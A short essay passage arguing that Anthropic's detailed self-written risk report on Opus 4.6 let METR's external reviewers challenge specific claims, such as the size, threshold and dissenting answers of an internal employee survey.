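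When reviewers are scarce, a detailed self-written report lets them focus on the claims that matter. METR begins most of its objections to the Opus 4.6 report by quoting a sentence from it. METR could challenge the employee survey because Anthropic had published the number of participants, the threshold and, in the system card, the five inconvenient answers. If Anthropic had written only that its staff considered the risk low, METR would have had much less to question and might never have learned that one of the 16 people surveyed had not answered.
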